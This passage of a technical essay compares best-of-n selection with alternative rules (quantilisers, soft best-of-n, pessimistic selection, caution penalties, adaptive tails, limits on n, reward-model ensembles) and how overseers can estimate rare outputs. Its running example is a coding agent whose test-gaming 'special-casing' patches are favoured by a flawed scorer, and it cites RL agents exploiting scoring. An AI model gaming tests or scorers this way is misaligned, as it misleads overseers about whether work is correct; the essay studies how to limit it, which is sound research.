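Two of their methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the target. Another, *quadratic logit decomposition*, doesn't need to find such an input. It records the model's internal activations on n ordinary inputs and splits each activation into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target. This method assumes the two parts vary independently.

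Importance sampling gave the best results, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't need an example of an input that produces the rare output, because finding one can be much harder than estimating how common such inputs are. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random, so it is easy to estimate the probability of a particular string but practically impossible to find an input that produces it.

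The ranking of methods depends on how researchers score them. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities, partly because their measure of error was undefined for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an overseer wouldn't have the true probabilities. They propose a scoring rule that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user set how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often gave exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which is the worst possible estimate to multiply by n because the result is zero however large n is.

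Parulekar and Liu also introduce a method based on *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on for nine thresholds, the probability of passing them all is one in a billion. At each threshold, the method discards the activations that fail, copies those that pass, and randomly changes the copies so that they spread out again. This amounts to repeated threshold filtering with a count of the samples that pass each time.

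They tested the method on Wu and Hilton's models and target probabilities. When underestimates and overestimates are about equally bad, multilevel splitting beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates are much worse, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to estimate too high. An overseer who wants a cautious upper estimate of a catastrophic risk might therefore prefer quadratic logit decomposition, even though it is less accurate.

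Applying either method to best-of-n would require a lot more work. The experiments estimate the probability of a single token over random inputs, whereas a special-casing patch is a long output sampled on a fixed prompt. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about probably involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world.

### How developers test systems that select

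Most safety tests examine single samples. Jones and colleagues describe the standard practice as collecting a set of prompts, generating one output for each and checking whether any output shows the behaviour being tested for. Angell and colleagues also note that existing tests take only one or a few outputs per prompt. OpenAI uses GPT-5.5's results as a proxy for GPT-5.5 Pro's unless it expects Pro's parallel setting to matter.

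How well single samples predict the selected outputs depends on the behaviour and on how many candidates the system draws. If 1,000 single outputs are all clean, the base rate is probably below 0.3%. The rate among selected outputs could then be up to 1.2% for best-of-4, which may be acceptable, but up to 17% for best-of-64. The developer also needs evidence for any expectation about whether selection matters, because the mistakes that selection amplifies rarely appear in single samples.

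A developer can get that evidence by running best-of-64 on the same 1,000 prompts and checking the selected responses, which takes 64,000 samples but no more reading than before. Reading a few more of the top-ranked candidates for each prompt would also give estimates for smaller values of n. If the system merges or revises its candidates instead of choosing one, the pool calculation does not apply, and the developer has to run the complete system and read its outputs.

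## Selection rules that keep chosen outputs closer to typical ones

A developer can replace best-of-n with a different selection rule rather than test best-of-n more thoroughly. A new rule can raise the average true utility of the chosen outputs and, separately, make them easier to anticipate for overseers who know only typical samples. The largest density ratio is a useful guide to how far a rule can upset those overseers' expectations, because no behaviour class can become more common by a larger factor. It is only an upper limit, though, and the experiments below measured only how good the chosen outputs were, not whether overseers could predict them.

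### Choosing at random from the top candidates

The simplest alternative to best-of-n draws n candidates, ranks them by proxy score and picks one at random from the top m. Each candidate has at most a one-in-m chance of being picked, so no output becomes more than n/m times as likely as in the base distribution. Setting m = 1 gives best-of-n. When n is large, the rule is close to a quantiliser with q = m/n.

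In the running example, a batch of 100 patches contains 0.1 special-casing patches on average, and they always rank at the top. A random choice from the top 10 therefore returns a special-casing patch about 1% of the time, compared with 9.5% for best-of-100. The table shows other values of m. The average scores are in standard deviations above the mean and assume a separate model in which scores are normally distributed.

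| Random choice from | Largest density ratio | Average score | Correct patch | Ordinary failure | Special-casing patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 of 100 | 100 | 2.51 | 90.5% | almost never | 9.5% |
| Top 10 of 100 | 10 | 1.73 | 99.0% | almost never | 1.0% |
| Top 20 of 100 | 5 | 1.39 | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Top 50 of 100 | 2 | 0.79 | 60.0% | 39.8% | 0.2% |

The rule lowers the average score. If the scorer were perfect, true utility would fall by the same amount. In the running example, when the choice is made from the top 10 or 20, the only score lost is what the scorer had added by mistake, and true utility rises.

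Best-of-10 has the same largest density ratio as a random choice from the top 10 of 100, but its average score is only 1.54 and it returns a correct patch 96.2% of the time. Drawing 90 more samples and choosing randomly from the top 10 therefore removes almost all the ordinary failures without making special-casing more common.

If an overseer reads 3,000 typical samples and none shows the behaviour, they can be 95% confident that it makes up less than 1% of the outputs chosen from the top 10 of 100, compared with less than 10% for best-of-100. Everyday forecasts benefit less, since a forecast that is wrong for 5% of typical patches could still be wrong for half of the chosen ones. Lowering that limit to 10% requires a density ratio of at most 2, which reduces the share of correct patches in the example to 60%.

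*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a version of this rule for language models. The developer fixes a limit M on the density ratio, and the system picks at random from the top n/M candidates, rounded up. With M fixed, drawing more candidates makes the cut-off more accurate without making the selection stronger. With M = 10 and n = 1,000, the rule still returns a special-casing patch 1% of the time, while best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time.

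The rule only approximates a quantiliser. Sriraman and Block state that the probability of any event differs between the two by at most 1/n, but the difference can be larger. When the system chooses from the top 10 of 100, about 12% of its choices come from below the base distribution's top 10%, because the cut-off varies from batch to batch. The two rules' win rates do differ by at most 1/n, and Sriraman and Block's proof relies only on that.

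A developer who distrusts the top-ranked candidates could always take a lower one, such as the tenth of 100. In the running example, this almost never returns a special-casing patch. But the rule concentrates its choices around the 91st percentile, where the density ratio reaches about 14, so a mistake there would be more common than under a random choice from the top 10. The rule also discards the best answers when the scorer ranks them correctly.

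Carey's 2019 experiments with quantilisers were an early test of the same idea. Besides the hopping robot, they included a car that was supposed to climb out of a valley to a finishing line but was scored on how far to the right it was. A reinforcement learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing. In the pinball game, an agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely.

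The amount of data may explain why a quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task. The top 1% contained about 38 demonstrations for hopping, nine for the car and four for pinball, so the car and pinball quantilisers had very little training data.

### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n also picks at random from the batch, but gives higher-scoring candidates better odds. The probability of picking a candidate is proportional to exp(λ × score). With λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-n. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) derives soft best-of-n as the rule that maximises the expected score plus a bonus for randomness.

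If scores lie between 0 and 1, a candidate's weight is at most exp(λ) and each rival's is at least 1. The density ratio is therefore at most

n / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−λ)),

and the logarithm of this is the limit that Aminian and colleagues prove for the KL divergence. With 100 candidates, the largest possible density ratio is 17 at λ = 3 and 60 at λ = 5. It can't exceed exp(λ) however many candidates the system draws, but at λ = 10 that is about 22,000, which is no practical protection.

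When Khalaf and colleagues built an error into the top 5% of a scorer's range, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ beat best-of-n by 10%. In their tests with noisily trained reward models, it also matched best-of-n's peak performance without the later collapse. Aminian and colleagues find that smoothing helps most when the scorer is poor. With a good scorer, the rule sometimes passes over a better candidate.

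Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which runs ordinary best-of-n with a random number of candidates. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and uses the result as n. An output at score quantile u then has a density ratio of

(μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)),

which is highest at the top of the ranking, where it equals μ + 1, the average number of candidates.

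Best-of-Poisson gives overseers no more protection than best-of-n. With an average of 100 candidates, it returns a special-casing patch 9.5% of the time, the same as best-of-100. Its advantage is that it closely approximates the exponential weighting that KL-penalised training is meant to produce. When scores are evenly spread, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. A developer can therefore approximate training at many KL-penalty strengths by changing the average number of candidates, without training a model for each.

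### Pessimistic selection

In Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, the probability of an output rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially. The density ratio of an output is

max(0, (score − c)/β),

where β sets how cautious the rule is and c is a cut-off that makes the ratios average to 1 over the base distribution. The system first estimates c from the batch. It then goes through the candidates in order, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more ordinary draw.

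If scores lie between 0 and R, the density ratio is at most R/β + 1. With R/β = 10 the limit is 11, whereas exponential weighting at the same setting could reach 22,000. The linear rule is also much less sensitive to a single inflated score. In the earlier example, where correct patches score 1, raising the score of special-casing patches from 1.01 to 2 increased their share from 0.4% to 98.7% under exponential weighting, but only from 0.4% to 5.3% under the linear rule with β = 0.02. This protection depends on scores being bounded. If special-casing patches scored 21 or more, the linear rule would return only those patches.

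The next table compares the rules at settings that all limit the density ratio to about 10. It applies soft best-of-n and pessimistic selection to score quantiles, and assumes enough candidates for both to reach their ideal distributions.

| Rule | Correct patch | Ordinary failure | Special-casing patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 96.2% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Best-of-Poisson, average of 10 candidates | 94.4% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
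| Soft best-of-n, λ = 10 | 94.1% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Pessimistic selection, β = 0.02 | 99.0% | never | 1.0% |
| Random choice from the top 10 of 100 | 99.0% | almost never | 1.0% |

Special-casing is equally common under all five rules because it ranks at the very top, where each rule reaches its largest density ratio. The rules differ only in how many ordinary failures they select. A developer worried about rare behaviour at the top of the ranking should therefore limit the density ratio first, then choose among the rules by their usefulness and the compute they need.

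Huang and colleagues compared pessimistic selection with best-of-8,192 using the small model Phi-3-Mini, three benchmarks and four reward models. Pessimistic selection had higher average accuracy in eight of the 12 combinations of benchmark and reward model. The clearest difference was on GSM8K with the OASST reward model, where best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% and pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9%. In the four combinations where best-of-n did better, its lead was less than one percentage point. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

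The comparison favours pessimistic selection, because the researchers used the best β for it but did not tune n for best-of-n. In one GSM8K experiment they also returned the best-of-n winner whenever the pessimistic rule accepted no candidate. Those cases lose the lower limit on the density ratio, so an overseer who relies on that limit would want to keep the original fallback of an ordinary draw.

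### Penalising unusual candidates

Yu and colleagues object that pessimistic selection is too conservative, because it holds back every move away from the base distribution, including moves towards better answers. Their alternative, called caution, lowers the scores of individual candidates that look unfamiliar to the reward model.

Caution uses a small network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses. The network's predictions are less accurate for responses unlike those it was trained on. The system multiplies the squared prediction error by a constant, subtracts the result from the candidate's score, and picks the candidate with the highest adjusted score. Training requires prompts and sampled responses but no labels, and the extra check takes about as much computation as scoring the response.

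The table shows accuracy with 512 candidates, including for a version that picks the candidate with the smallest prediction error without using the reward model's score.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Much of the gain on GSM8K comes from avoiding a decline that a smaller n would also avoid, since the reward model alone reached 79.3% at its best n. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model alone reached 17.3% at its best n, above the combination's 11.0% at n = 512. On two of the three benchmarks, ignoring the reward model's score worked better than using it. This suggests the reward model was poor on those tasks, so the results don't show how much caution would help a good one.

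The choice of activations matters. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, predicting the reward model's activations gave 81.0% with 512 candidates, while predicting a random network's gave 74.9% at the same strength. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K problems, so its gains on the other two benchmarks show it can work on unfamiliar prompts.

Caution still picks the highest-scoring of n candidates, so it doesn't lower the limit on the density ratio, and a class of behaviour could become up to 512 times as common. But it might make chosen outputs easier to anticipate in practice, because it directly favours candidates that resemble typical ones. How much it helps depends on which resemblances the network detects. A special-casing patch is ordinary code in familiar syntax, so its penalty might be small. If the penalty moved it below the correct patches, it would almost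 disappear from the chosen outputs. Otherwise, best-of-100 would still choose it 9.5% of the time.

### Adapting to the shape of the score tail

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that no fixed degree of caution suits every prompt. Their rule examines the highest scores in each batch and moves between soft best-of-n and linear weighting accordingly. It scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and measures how far each of the top √n candidates is from the maximum, compared with the next candidate below them. The average logarithm of these ratios is an estimate κ of how heavy the tail is. A parameter α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀) then sets the weights,

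(1 + (α − 1)·score/λ)^(1/(α − 1)),

where λ is a temperature, with lower values selecting harder. These weights are exponential when α is close to 1 and linear when it is 2.

"Heavy" here means that many outputs score close to the maximum; it doesn't describe the scorer's errors. A single outlier also affects the estimate. Suppose 99 of 100 candidates score 0.5 and one scores 0.99. With κ₀ = 0.1, κ is 0.39 and α is 1.8. At λ = 0.1, the rule picks the outlier about 2% of the time, while soft best-of-n picks it 58% of the time and best-of-n always does. This is a large improvement if the outlier's high score is a mistake, but the rule also usually discards an outlier that is the one excellent answer in the batch, because scores alone can't distinguish the two cases.

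Hsu and colleagues tested the rule with up to 1,024 candidates on maths and multiple-choice questions, using base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models. They report that it reached higher accuracy than pessimistic selection, which stopped improving early, and avoided the decline in accuracy seen with best-of-n. A test with a reward model as the judge gave similar results. The estimate of the tail is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, and many practical uses fall in that range. The developer must also choose κ₀, λ and the number of top scores to examine.

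The density ratio is harder to limit in advance because α depends on the batch. With λ = 0.1 and 100 candidates, the limit is 10 when the weights are linear and almost 100 when they are exponential. An overseer who doesn't know which prompts the system will receive can rely only on the larger figure.

### Limiting n

Drawing fewer candidates is the most direct way to lower the largest density ratio. It also saves computation, but the developer has to decide how many to draw.

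HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, uses a calibration set of outputs with both proxy scores and true utilities. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles and finds the setting at which a little more selection would no longer change average true utility. For soft best-of-n, this happens when score and true utility are uncorrelated among the chosen outputs. For best-of-n, it solves

∫₀¹ Q(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0,

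where Q(u) is the average true utility at quantile u. In the running example the solution is about 16.5, which the method rounds to 16, the best whole number. The same method can choose μ for Best-of-Poisson. It assumes that average utility has only one turning point, so it could settle on the wrong one when there are several.

HedgeTune is designed to improve average true utility, not to keep outputs predictable. At n = 16, special-casing is 16 times as common as in typical samples, which the method allows because a special-casing patch counts as no worse than any other failure. The best n would be 10 if one such patch did as much harm as ten correct patches do good, and 4 if it did as much harm as a hundred do good. Finding these values would require a calibration set with examples of special-casing, which occurs once in 1,000 samples, and labels that reflect its harm.

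Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the reward model's scores for a problem, and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones. If the incorrect answers' scores vary more, the rule calculates n*, the rough number of candidates at which the best incorrect score matches the best correct one, and stops there if the planned batch is larger. For example, if the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, n* is about 23, so a system that planned to generate 100 candidates would stop at 23. They report that their experiments support the rule.

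The rule depends on the scorer giving correct answers higher scores on average. Four of the reward models in the earlier Python audit scored incorrect programs higher, so for them the rule would mistake each group for the other and might recommend more sampling when a single sample was best. The rule can also miss rare mistakes. Most batches of 100 patches in the running example contain no special-casing, so the two fitted distributions would describe ordinary failures and correct patches, and the scores would give no warning of special-casing.

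Stopping early reduces the average number of candidates drawn, which lowers the limit on how much selection can favour any class of behaviour, even if a few batches are large. If a system decides when to stop by looking only at candidates it has already drawn, the probability that its chosen output belongs to a class with base probability p is at most p times the average number of draws. The density ratio between chosen and base outputs is therefore at most the average batch size.

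### Combining several reward models

A developer can also keep the same selection rule and improve the scorer by averaging the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble. The title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues cite, states the paper's conclusion that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Averaging scores from several reward models removes only part of the problem, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. In the earlier model with normal utility and errors, the best-of-100 winner has an average utility of 1.77 with one scorer and would have 2.51 with a perfect scorer. Averaging four scorers with independent errors halves the typical error and raises the winner's utility to 2.24. If half of each scorer's error variance is common to all of them, four scorers give only 1.97, and adding more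 can't raise it above 2.05.

Special-casing is rare, but if every scorer ranks it first, best-of-100 chooses it 9.5% of the time however many scorers there are. A stricter rule that uses each candidate's lowest score would almost eliminate special-casing if just one scorer recognised it, but would also reject good answers that any one scorer underrated. Both rules have the same limit on the density ratio, n, and each extra scorer adds computation.

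### Whether plain best-of-n is suboptimal

Huang and colleagues claim that best-of-n is suboptimal even with the best choice of n. They measure the gap between the expected true utility of the chosen output and that of a target distribution of good outputs. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on base samples. They prove that no selection rule can guarantee a gap smaller than a multiple of ε, and that pessimistic selection achieves this bound. Best-of-n can only guarantee a gap proportional to ε^(2/3). If ε is 0.001, the guaranteed gap is 0.001 for pessimistic selection and 0.01 for best-of-n, ignoring constants and logarithms.

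Best-of-n does worse because n controls both how many candidates are searched and how strongly the rule favours high scores. Finding a rare good output requires many candidates, but drawing more of them also makes the rule favour high scores more strongly, including mistaken ones. Pessimistic selection controls the two separately, using n for the search and β for the strength of selection. Its advantage disappears when answers are simply right or wrong, which Huang and colleagues suggest is why their benchmarks showed few clear differences.

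Sriraman and Block reach the opposite conclusion using a different criterion, the win rate against typical samples, judged by true utility instead of proxy score. They measure the scorer's error by how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two typical samples. They argue that this pairwise approach is closer to practice, because developers train most reward models on pairwise comparisons and often evaluate chat models the same way. Like best-of-n, the criterion ignores the scale of the scores.

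By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The proofs against best-of-n rely on cases where a few rare outputs are very valuable, so missing them greatly lowers expected utility but barely lowers win rate. Sriraman and Block also construct cases in which pessimistic selection's shortfall from the target is arbitrarily many times larger than that of their top-n/M rule. They add that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, a tuned best-of-n mostly beat pessimistic selection on accuracy or needed fewer samples.

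But they agree that best-of-n fails when n is too large. Their upper bound on the loss from scoring errors is roughly n times the pairwise error. If the scorer in the running example gives equal scores to patches of the same kind, its pairwise error is 0.13%. For n = 100, the bound is then about 13%, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is close to the 9.5% of patches that special-case the tests. Their top-n/M rule replaces n with M in this product, so drawing more candidates doesn't raise the bound.

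The two results are compatible, and which one matters depends on the task. The win rate is a reasonable goal for a chatbot whose developers only care which of two replies people prefer. For an agent that can do damage, the win rate leaves out how bad a loss is. An agent that does better than a typical run 99% of the time and deletes a customer's data the other 1% has a win rate of 99%. The top-n/M rule is still useful for agents that can do damage, because its limit on the density ratio holds for any measure of quality.
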